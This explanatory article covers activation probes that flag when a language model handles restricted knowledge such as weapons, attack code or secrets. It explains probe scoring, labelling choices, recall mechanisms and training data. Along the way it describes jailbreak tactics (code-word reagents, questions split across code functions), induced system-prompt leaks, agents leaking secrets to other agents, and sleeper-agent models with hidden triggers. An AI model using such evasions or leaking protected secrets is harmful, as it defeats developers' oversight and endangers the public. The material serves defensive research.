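# Using internal probes to detect when a language model is about to reveal restricted knowledge

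## What a probe is and what it is meant to guard

A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing text and outputs a score for some property of that text. Developers train probes to detect when a model is handling restricted knowledge, which is information they have decided the model should not give out, such as a synthesis route for a nerve agent, working attack code or a private person's address. The probe can flag this while the model is still processing the request or partway through the answer. The developer's software can then stop the answer, pass the conversation to a more careful check, or hand it to a weaker model.

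### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer combines the vector with information from earlier tokens, computes a result and adds it to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

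Activations are the numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. The model's weights stay fixed after training, while its activations are computed afresh for every text and normally discarded. Researchers call the running vector for a token the residual stream. If x is the vector that enters a layer and r(x) is the layer's output, then x + r(x) goes on to the next layer, so earlier results remain in the sum. By the middle layers, the vector for the word "it" can differ depending on whether "it" refers to a cake or a bomb.

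### The linear probe

The simplest probe applies one formula to an activation vector x:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of x, and b is a single number. The product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as an estimated probability that the text is restricted.

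Take a vector of only three numbers, x = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and suppose that training has produced w = (0.8, −0.4, 1.2) and b = −1.5. Then

w·x + b = 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.1

and sigmoid(1.1) is about 0.75. For a token with x = (0.5, 1.0, 0.5), the sum is −0.9 and p is about 0.29. A detector that raises the alarm above 0.5 would flag the 0.75 and let the 0.29 pass.

To find w and b, a developer collects texts labelled restricted or innocent, runs them through the model and records the activations. A standard fitting procedure then adjusts w and b until p is high for the restricted texts and low for the innocent ones. This does not change the language model. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far x lies along it. A linear probe therefore works only where a flat boundary separates most restricted cases from most innocent ones. The probe scores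 each token separately, and more elaborate designs differ largely in how they combine these scores.

Probes began as a research instrument. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached them to image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. In one of these networks, ResNet-50, probe error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block of layers. Researchers at Anthropic later used probes for detection. They had trained "sleeper agent" models to switch to harmful behaviour on a hidden trigger, and linear probes on the residual stream predicted when a model would switch.

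By January 2026, two developers had reported probes for production systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work on detecting requests for cyberattacks, which informed the probes running in Google's public Gemini models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Claude that checks for help with weapons and was tested for a month on live traffic. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that "activation classifiers" can stop unsafe answers from two of the company's models during generation. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 described a probe that screens all traffic and passes whatever looks related to cybersecurity to a separate classifier.

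### What developers restrict

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are the standard case. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) justifies restricting this knowledge, even though many of the individual facts are public, on the grounds that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn scattered facts into a workable plan. Specialists call this gain uplift and measure it against what the same person could do without the model. Amazon's own threshold, described in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), is expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.

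The underlying knowledge is common in current models. Amazon found that Nova 2.0 Lite had scores typical of frontier models on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. So the developer has to distinguish between closely related uses of this knowledge. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of Claude, which should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

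The danger from attack code is well documented, but such code is harder to separate from legitimate work. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign reported in late 2025 in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly thirty organisations. But as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful requests closely resemble the everyday work of people who defend computer systems. For example, Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers more often work with those.

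Personal data poses a different problem because the same telephone number may be harmless on a company's website but dangerous if a stalker gets it. OpenAI filters its training data to reduce the personal information in it, but this filtering cannot remove personal information that a user pastes into a conversation or that a model finds on the web.

Restricted knowledge also includes secrets given to the model for a particular product. A business that builds a product on a language model may put a password, an unreleased price list or confidential instructions in hidden text before the conversation, and a user may try to extract them. The model's developer has usually never seen the secret, so it cannot collect examples of it in advance.

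The list is a policy choice, and developers add to it. For Claude Fable 5, for instance, Anthropic added classifiers to detect requests for help building rival frontier models and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers (*System Card*, 2026). But published work on production probes deals mostly with weapons and attack code.

### The other safeguards

Trained refusal is the oldest of these safeguards. Developers train the model on examples of requests it should decline, until it declines similar ones by itself. Attackers respond with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give an answer it is trained to refuse. Kramár and colleagues judge current training too fragile to suffice alone. A simple choice between answering and refusing also works poorly for dual-use subjects, because a general answer may be safe when a detailed one is not. OpenAI therefore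 trained its GPT-5 models to give "safe-completions", which aim to help as much as the safety policy allows.

A text classifier is a separate model that evaluates the text of the prompt, the answer or both. An output filter checks the answer, and an exchange classifier checks the answer together with the prompt. Anthropic uses Claude models as classifiers, either with suitable instructions or with special training. It trained the first Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules. In Anthropic's tests, they reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The drawback is that a second model also has to process the text.

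Unlearning changes a trained model, usually through further training, so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. Where it works, a jailbreak has little left to extract. But unlearning cannot remove a secret supplied in the prompt, and it takes the knowledge away from everyone, including people with good reason to use it. A detector can be relaxed for some users without changing the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and Anthropic relaxes some of the safeguards on Mythos for vetted organisations.

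Developers combine these methods. OpenAI, for example, layers trained refusals, classifiers that work during the conversation, and detection that runs afterwards.

### Why read activations at all

One reason to use a probe is that it needs little extra computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway to answer, so the only added work is the probe's own arithmetic. A linear probe on a vector of 4,000 numbers needs about 8,000 operations per token. A separate language model needs roughly two operations per parameter per token, so even a small one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, a million times as many. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the overhead of using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 25%. They assume about 0.1% for a linear probe, but this figure is illustrative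 because the true one depends on confidential details of the model. These figures leave out some work, such as fitting the probe. A probe fits only the model whose activations it was fitted to, so a new model generally needs a new probe.

Activations may also show meaning that the written text hides. In Anthropic's tests, attackers got models to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so the text available to an output filter resembles a recipe. But to write a useful answer, the model has to represent internally what the code words stand for, and a probe may be able to detect that representation.

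Alain and Bengio noted that a layer cannot contain more information about the input than the input itself does, but the form of that information matters. Their example was a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code, which contains the whole image but which no person could decode quickly enough to escape. Later layers rearrange the useful information so that a linear classifier can find it. An exchange classifier, which receives the same words as the model, could in principle recover the same meaning, but it would have to do the decoding itself.

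Anthropic also describes probes as harder to fool, arguing that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that probes save compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared scores on jailbreak attempts and found that a probe agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other. The probe therefore picks up something different, which makes it useful alongside a text classifier, but this doesn't show that it can resist an attacker who targets it directly. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might be more vulnerable to such attacks than separate classifiers, partly because probes sit inside the model under attack.

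### Counting catches and false alarms

A probe gives each case a score, and the detector flags the case if the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of restricted cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but never raise them. The table gives invented counts for a test on 100 restricted and 10,000 innocent conversations.

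| Threshold | Restricted cases flagged | Innocent cases flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 | 1,000 | 95% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 80 | 100 | 80% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 10 | 50% | 0.1% |

Innocent conversations vastly outnumber restricted ones in real use, so even an FPR of 1% produces many false alarms. If one conversation in 10,000 is restricted, a million conversations contain 100 restricted ones. At a threshold of 0.80, the detector catches 80 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms. This is why developers usually fix a low FPR and then report the TPR they reach. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had Claude Fable 5 assess its own conversations after each answer and reported a TPR of 78% at an FPR of 1%. They treated a stronger classifier's verdicts as correct, so the 78% measures agreement with that classifier.

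To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot TPR against FPR at every threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen restricted case scores higher than a randomly chosen unrestricted one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC weights all false positive rates (FPRs) equally, even though a usable detector has to operate below 1%, a range that takes up only a hundredth of the plot's width. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore use a log-space AUROC, which spaces FPR values logarithmically from 0.1% to 10%, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They prefer it to the true positive rate at a single FPR, which they found too noisy.

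For the invented counts, with straight lines between the points, the plain AUROC is about 0.96, and roughly nine-tenths of that area lies at false positive rates above 10%. The log-space version, scaled so that a perfect detector scores 1, is only about 0.76. Anthropic reported AUROC scores above 99% for its sleeper-agent probes, but even a score that high doesn't determine how many cases a detector would catch at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

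## Choosing what to detect: topic, intent, recall or disclosure

A probe's true and false positive rates depend on which cases the developer counts as restricted. Published work uses several definitions, and a probe that does well under one can do badly under another.

A topic label marks any text about a sensitive subject. An intent label marks requests from users who want something harmful. A recall label marks cases in which the model retrieves a specific restricted fact that it learned in training, whether or not it writes the fact down. A disclosure label marks answers that already contain restricted content.

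### One recipe under four labels

Suppose a bakery sells a ginger cake whose secret ingredient is black cardamom. The recipe leaked and ended up in a language model's training data, and the developer has decided that the model should not reveal the ingredient.

| What happens | Topic | Intent | Recall | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks when the bakery opened, and the model gives the year | Yes | No | No | No |
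| A rival asks for the ingredient in order to copy the cake; the model retrieves it but refuses to answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The rival asks another model, which never saw the recipe and invents "cinnamon" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A customer with an allergy asks which spices the cake contains, and the model names black cardamom | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An employee pastes in the recipe and asks for a French translation | Yes | No | No | Yes |

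All five cases involve the same subject, so a topic probe would flag every one, including the question about the opening year. An intent probe would flag the rival both times, but it could not distinguish a model that has the recipe from one that makes it up. It would also miss the customer with the allergy, who has a good reason to ask but still receives the secret. In the employee's case, the model copies the ingredient from the prompt, so it doesn't need to retrieve it from its weights, and the person who receives it already has the recipe.

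Recall is the hardest of the four to label because it happens inside the model. People can judge topic and disclosure by reading the conversation, and they can at least guess the intent. To label recall, a researcher needs separate evidence that the model holds the fact and is using it. A correct answer is fairly good evidence, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model recalled the fact. The second row of the table just assumes that the model retrieved the ingredient before it refused.

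### What the main studies measure

The probe Anthropic described for Claude Fable 5.1 detects a topic, since it forwards anything that looks related to cybersecurity. Most of the other main studies measure intent or disclosure.

Kramár and colleagues measured intent. They probed only Gemini 2.5 Flash's processing of its input and left probes on its answers to future work. Their innocent examples included "hard negatives", which closely resemble attacks, so the probes had to learn more than the topic. But the design did not require the probes to learn whether Gemini could supply the attack requested in a prompt.

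In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues labelled whole exchanges, prompt and answer together, by whether they contain harmful content that calls for a refusal. Their probe scores each token as the model writes, so its target is disclosure. Because each exchange has one label, a harmless opening sentence gets the same label as the dangerous steps after it, and the training method has to allow for this.

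Detecting intent or disclosure gives only indirect evidence of recall. A probe can score well on intent by detecting how people word harmful requests, and on disclosure by detecting the format of detailed technical instructions, even if the model's weights don't contain the restricted fact. In practice the targets overlap, because a model that writes a correct and detailed answer about a weapon usually draws the content from its weights. Even so, a good test score doesn't show which of these signals the probe relies on.

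### How a model recalls a fact

Each layer of a language model has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one through separate units called attention heads. The MLP processes each token's vector separately. It has thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron is active.

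In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". For each model, they used about 1,200 such queries that it completed correctly.

The process begins at the last token of the subject's name, here "Music". Over the early and middle layers, this token's vector accumulates information about the subject. Geva and colleagues showed this by converting the vector into a ranking of words, using the same operation that a model uses to choose its next token. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Most of this information comes from the early MLPs. Switching off ten consecutive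 early MLPs at this token reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off the attention parts reduced it by less than 30%.

Meanwhile, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers then use it to extract the matching attribute, "Apple", from the subject's vector. Geva and colleagues established this order by blocking attention from the last token to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers.

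Just before the extraction step, the subject's vector ranked the answer about 1,000th among words, on average. In 68% of the queries to GPT-2, the attention part of at least one layer then ranked the answer first.

This affects where a recall probe should read. In the bakery example, the vector at the cake's name may carry some trace of the cardamom even when a customer asks only about the opening year. A probe there could detect that the model has a lot of information about the cake. To detect that the model is retrieving the ingredient, the probe would probably have to read the last token of the prompt, in the later layers, where the extraction happens. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) uses two similar probes. Its "fact probe" reads the token that names an entity to test whether the model has retrieved the raw fact, and its "answer probe" reads the end of the query to test whether the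 model has worked out the answer.

The right layers to probe differ between models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLPs play a key role in storing facts in GPT-type models, but in Qwen-type models facts are concentrated more in the attention modules. Geva and colleagues' experiments also cover only the first token of a short answer. A synthesis route consists of many facts and steps, which the model presumably retrieves one after another as it writes, so a probe at the end of the prompt could catch only the beginning of that process.

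In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that they usually had to switch off many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still follow how the model arrives at it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced single steps of recall, such as going from a city to its state, to small sets of neurons.

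The same neuron can also contribute to more than one fact. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds the word "John" for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An alarm tied to this neuron alone would also be triggered by harmless questions about the Gospel. A linear probe on the residual stream does not rely on one neuron, because it reads the sum of what all the neurons and attention heads have added.

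### Signals of knowing and not knowing

A model's activations differ depending on whether it has the relevant knowledge, which gives a recall probe something to detect. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. It classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if the model got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

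They then used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. They looked for features that separate the two groups at the last token of the entity's name. Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four entity types. For example, a known-entity feature responded to "LeBron James", and an unknown-entity feature responded to an invented player called Wilson Brown. The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers. Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

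These features affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues artificially raised the "unknown" feature in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, far more than before. Raising the "known" feature made it invent facts about people who don't exist. The "unknown" feature also reduced later heads' attention to the entity's name, including in the heads that extract attributes. This connects the signal to the recall mechanism that Geva and colleagues described. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

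The signal is still too coarse for a developer guarding one specific fact, because it concerns the entity, and a model can know a nerve agent's name, history and effects without knowing a workable way to make it. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal tied to the particular question. They found a feature in another model, Gemma 2B, that predicted just before the answer whether it would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.73. That is well above chance but much too weak for an alarm that needs a low false positive rate.

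Other work separates the information a model holds from what it is about to write. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe on the activations to find the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model, and the second often exceeded 90% accuracy. A model can therefore carry information about the right answer and still write a wrong one, which supports treating recall and disclosure as separate targets. But multiple-choice prompts include the correct option, so the model only has to identify it and does not have to recall it.

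*LUMOS* (2026) also measures recognition. Its probe reads the activations at the last token of a question and answer to tell whether the answer is correct. This can show that a model holds a fact even if the model never states it. But the tester has to supply the answer, so the method is better suited to auditing what a model has learned than to serving as a live alarm.

### When the model knows nothing useful

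Suppose a developer tests a topic probe on 100 requests for secret recipes, and the model knows 20 of the recipes. If the probe flags all 100, its true positive rate under the topic label is 100%. But only 20 of those flags could have stopped a leak. In the other 80 cases, the developer blocked an answer the model would have made up.

Treating the alarms as evidence that the model has the knowledge would be a larger error. The developer might then call a weak model dangerous, or decide that unlearning had failed, because the topic still sets off the probe. The unlearning may well have failed, since Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge. An invented answer can also be harmful, and some guesses will be partly right, but that risk is different from revealing a known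 secret.

A simple way to check whether a probe detects recall rather than topic or intent is to ask the model for an ingredient in a cake it knows, then ask the same question about a cake that does not exist. A topic or intent probe should score the two prompts similarly, while a recall probe should score the first clearly higher. Researchers can run this check with harmless facts, as Ferrando and colleagues did with invented players. None of the probe studies on weapons or attack code described so far reports such a comparison.

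Detecting a user's harmful intent has some value even when the model lacks the knowledge to answer, because a developer may want to suspend someone who repeatedly asks how to make nerve agents.

### When a probe can act

Because a model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first token, a probe can act at several moments.

| Moment | Information available | What the developer can still prevent |
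|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | The request and the model's preparation for its answer | The whole answer |
| First tokens of the answer | Also whether the model is starting to comply or to refuse | Most of a long answer, but perhaps not a one-word secret |
| Throughout the answer | Also the content as it appears | Whatever the user has not yet received |

Researchers often probe at the end of the prompt, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) explains why. The vector at the last prompt token summarises the whole prompt and is one linear step from the scores for the first word of the answer, and text the model writes later cannot affect it. The same study warns that a probe may find a property there that the model does not use.

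The clearest evidence that this vector predicts the coming answer is from programming. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a linear probe on it to predict whether the code the model was about to write would pass its tests. The average AUROC over 50 random splits of the tasks was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone. A probe like this would interest a developer who restricts attack code, because working code is far more dangerous than broken code. But the study used ordinary programming tasks, and prompt length is an easy baseline to beat. The probe may partly detect how hard a task looks, which a person could also judge from the text.

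*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this alternative more strictly. Looped models run text through the same layers several times. A probe used activations from 48 tokens into a model's reasoning, only in cases where the model had not yet stated an answer. It predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.52 for a probe on surface features of the text. But only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. A stronger predictor based on the visible text also did about as well as the activations at telling questions apart. The activations still helped to distinguish two answers to the same question, which is more relevant to recall because the topic and difficulty are the same.

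If a model writes a long private chain of reasoning before answering, the developer has extra time, because a probe can monitor the reasoning before the user receives any of the answer.

The first tokens of an answer usually show whether a model that has learned to refuse will do so. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo et al., 2025) uses this without reading activations. It appends typical openings to the prompt, such as "Of course, let's work through this step by step" and "I'm sorry, but I can't provide help on that", and computes how likely the model is to write each. The score is the average log-probability of the refusing openings minus that of the agreeing ones, so a high score means the model leans towards refusal.

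On five sets of harmful and innocent prompts, the method's average F1 score was between 79 and 86 out of 100 for eight open models. F1 accounts for both misses and false alarms. A rival method that trains a classifier on hidden states scored between 73 and 76, so access to activations doesn't guarantee a better detector. The labels describe whether a prompt is harmful, but the method scores each prompt by how inclined the model is to refuse it. A successful jailbreak makes the model inclined to comply, so it is likely to lower that score when the developer most needs an alarm.

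Running a probe throughout the answer can catch some requests that look harmless until the model begins to respond. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who split a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to put it together. Such attacks often became detectable once the answer had begun, because the model reassembled the question as it wrote. A probe that ran only at the end of the prompt would have to recognise the question while it was still in fragments.

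The drawback is that detection may come late. Stopping a long synthesis route after the second step still keeps most of it hidden, but a password may be fully revealed within a few tokens. The developer can briefly hold tokens back before showing them, though this slows the answer.

### Secrets, personal data and memorised text

When a secret is in a product's hidden instructions, the model can copy it from the prompt instead of recalling it from its weights, as it would a fact learned in training. The experiments on recall from weights therefore provide little evidence about such secrets. Probes for them usually target disclosure, and it matters in practice how early a probe can predict it.

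In *I've Decided to Leak*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied attempts to make models reveal these hidden instructions, or system prompts. They induced leaks and concluded that the model's activations already contained an intention to leak before it had written a single token. "Intent" here refers to the model's own inclination, so of the four targets, their probe predicts disclosure.

*The Model's Tell* (2026) accepts this result but notes that a probe needs access to the model's activations, which a business that rents a model usually lacks.

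Predicting a leak is harder when the model works as an agent, taking many actions in a row. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) examined agents that gave up a secret after another agent asked for it. The task was to predict whether gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, would leak in the current round or the next. When the study defined a leak as a message to a shared channel, neither a probe nor the best alternative monitor did much better than chance.

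The model usually leaked soon after the request, often with no earlier action for the probe to score. It nearly always copied the secret into a file first, usually with the entire block of settings that contained it. When the study counted writing this file as the leak, the results followed the same pattern as those for Qwen3-32B, the other model. A developer who watches only the messages between agents would therefore measure the probe against an event that comes too late.

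It can be difficult to tell whether an answer reveals a secret. *PrivDrift* (2026) has users mention private details such as a telephone number, moves most conversations on to other subjects for two to six turns, and then asks for the detail. A checker removes differences in formatting and searches the answer for the secret. A language model also judges whether the answer reveals all of the secret, a substantial part of it or enough to identify it. Both checks are a sensible way to label examples for a probe, although *PrivDrift* tests only answers, not activations.

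A model can leak information in ways that even a careful reader of its answers misses. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models were each given a secret number and refused all 160 direct requests for it, but statistical decoding showed that the same models still leaked the number to a measurable degree. An ordinary disclosure label would mark those refusals as safe, so a probe trained on such labels would not learn to detect this kind of leak.

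There is less evidence for probes on personal data and memorised text than for probes on system prompts. A home address that a model learned in training is stored in its weights, so the signals for known entities might help to detect it. But Ferrando and colleagues tested players, films, cities and songs, most of which appear many times in public text. Their experiments don't show whether the same features respond to a private person whose address appeared once or twice in the training data.

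## Collecting examples to train and test on

Training fits a probe to whatever property best separates the restricted examples from the innocent ones, even if the developer had a different property in mind. If every restricted example is a question and every innocent one is an instruction, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting questions. The developer therefore has to remove these shortcuts from the training examples, then test the probe on material where any remaining shortcuts no longer work.

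### Writing the rulebook

Collecting examples can begin with a written list of what is allowed and what is forbidden, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues published the constitution they used to train classifiers to detect text about chemical weapons. The forbidden half covers conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering Schedule 1 chemicals, and attempts to get around export controls or supplier screening.

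The permitted half is much longer and has three parts. The first is harmless chemistry, such as medicines, cleaning products and school laboratory work. The second is harmful requests outside chemistry, such as making a fake identity card, which this classifier should ignore because it covers only chemical weapons. The third is harmless requests on other subjects, several of which reuse words from the forbidden half. For example, the forbidden half includes scaling up production and concentrating an agent, while the permitted half includes scaling up agricultural production and improving concentration at work.

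Sharma and colleagues measured the value of the permitted half by training classifiers with and without the examples generated from it. Both versions also had a fixed pool of ordinary innocent text. Adding the examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%, and leaving out any one of the three parts made the classifiers worse. Innocent examples can help a classifier catch restricted ones by allowing the developer to lower the threshold. If the classifier gives innocent chemistry lower scores, a lower threshold catches more attacks without causing more false alarms.

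A rulebook is also easy to revise. When a classifier wrongly flags many questions on some subject, the developer can add that subject to the permitted half, generate new examples and retrain. This reduced false positives in Anthropic's preliminary experiments.

### Generating matched requests

A language model then turns the rules into examples. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse, because an ordinary model would decline to write many of the restricted examples. The helpful-only model wrote requests for each category, then both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed accidental refusals, some of which would otherwise have been labeled restricted.

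He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, built their training set for chemical weapons from matched requests. A language model first split Anthropic's chemical rulebook into single rules. A model also invented expert and amateur personas with different ways of speaking. The researchers took situations, such as role-play or an appeal to authority, from a published list of persuasion techniques. For every combination of rule, persona and situation, the model wrote a restricted request and a legitimate scientific question on a related topic.

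A hypothetical set of 20 rules, 30 personas and 10 situations would give 6,000 combinations, or 12,000 requests with a restricted and an innocent version of each. One combination might join a rule about acquiring controlled chemicals, a retired teacher, and a claim to be acting on a manager's orders. The teacher asks how to avoid a supplier's checks in the restricted version and how a school should store its acids in the innocent one. The persona and the excuse are the same in both versions, so neither the persona nor the excuse predicts the label.

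Asking a model directly for examples gives less variety. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a lot is at stake for someone. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the results relied too much on particular words, so they had the model write a varied list of situations before it wrote the examples.

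Developers also transform the finished examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or wrapping them in known jailbreaks. Anthropic's text classifiers generally improved as the number of transformations grew. A developer who transformed only the restricted examples would teach the probe to flag the transformation. Anthropic accepts this for new ciphers, because it treats any attempt to teach the model one as restricted, whatever the hidden message.

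Generated attacks need checking too, because poor ones can make a classifier worse. Sharma and colleagues recommend confirming that each attack gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

### Choosing hard negatives

Hard negatives matter most in fields such as cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. An intruder and an administrator testing a company's network may both ask how to find a weakness and prove that it can be exploited. If the innocent training examples are all recipes and holiday plans, a probe can separate them from the harmful ones by flagging any mention of a vulnerability. It would then wrongly flag the administrator's question.

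Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts choose and label short hard negatives for their Gemini probes. These include questions about how a past breach happened, requests to review code for weaknesses, and questions from students on security training sites. Experts are useful here because the label can depend on technical details that a general reader would miss. The probe selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of these hard negatives. A test with only ordinary prompts would have missed the much higher false alarm rate for security professionals.

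They also needed innocent conversations with several turns, because some attackers start with a harmless question and escalate. The hard negatives for this case are artificial conversations that develop like such an attack but never become malicious.

An innocent example can also be too similar to a restricted one. Sharma and colleagues used a model to generate attacks automatically, but some of the supposedly innocent examples from this process were so close to the forbidden categories that they added noise. The researchers left this data out when they trained their later chemical classifiers. A probe can learn little from two almost identical requests with opposite labels. A good hard negative therefore shares its subject, words and style with a restricted example, but the rules clearly allow it. If experts disagree about the label, the developer should clarify the rule before generating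 more examples like it.

Probes may still raise false alarms even with better examples. He et al. note that Anthropic's earlier probe data already included many harmless examples from the same field, yet technical terms still triggered alarms. They attribute this partly to how probes combine the scores of individual tokens.

### Labelling a whole exchange

Labelling whole exchanges causes trouble for a probe that scores every token, because a harmless opening shares the label of whatever follows it.

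Suppose that 100 answers open with the same harmless paragraph about the history of a chemical, and that 60 of them go on to give restricted details. In training, that paragraph counts as restricted 60 times and as innocent 40 times. The standard training loss for a score p is −log p if the label is restricted and −log(1 − p) if it is innocent. The average loss for the paragraph is therefore

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

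which is lowest at p = 0.6. Training pushes the score for a harmless paragraph up to 0.6, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would stop all 100 answers before any harm had begun.

Labelling each sentence separately would avoid this problem, but it takes far more work, and people may disagree about where the harm begins. Researchers at Anthropic and He et al. instead keep one label per exchange and change the loss to account for harmless openings.

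These labels also limit what a test can measure. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues count an attack as stopped if the detector raises an alarm at any point in the answer, and they acknowledge that this may understate how often attackers succeed. One remedy is to judge only the text the user would have received before the alarm. Sharma and colleagues did this for about 10,000 jailbreak attempts on a system guarded by text classifiers, and found that this text was already harmful in 117 of them.

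Labels can be hard or graded. A hard label is 1 for restricted or 0 for innocent, and in generated data it comes from the rule the model was told to illustrate. A graded label is a number in between, such as 0.7, produced by running a stronger classifier on the finished exchange. For a label of 0.7, the loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), where p is the probe's score, so training moves p towards 0.7.

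Graded labels from a stronger classifier can mark an example as borderline instead of forcing it into one class. They can also correct the label when the model that generated an example did not follow its rule. But the probe also learns the classifier's mistakes, and a test that relies on the same classifier will not reveal them.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe on scores from a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 instead of hard labels. They found that both kinds of label led to similar performance, though they give no figures. A developer without a strong classifier may therefore lose little by using hard labels, if the generated data is clean. Graded labels do not solve the problem of the harmless opening, because each exchange still has only one label.

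### Three datasets and what they hold back for testing

The simplest way to make a test set is to set aside a random fifth of the examples. This test is too easy for generated data, because the same rules and model produced both parts, so a probe can use the same shortcuts on both. A stricter test holds back whole groups of examples, such as all those that use one jailbreak technique, concern one product or come from one attacker.

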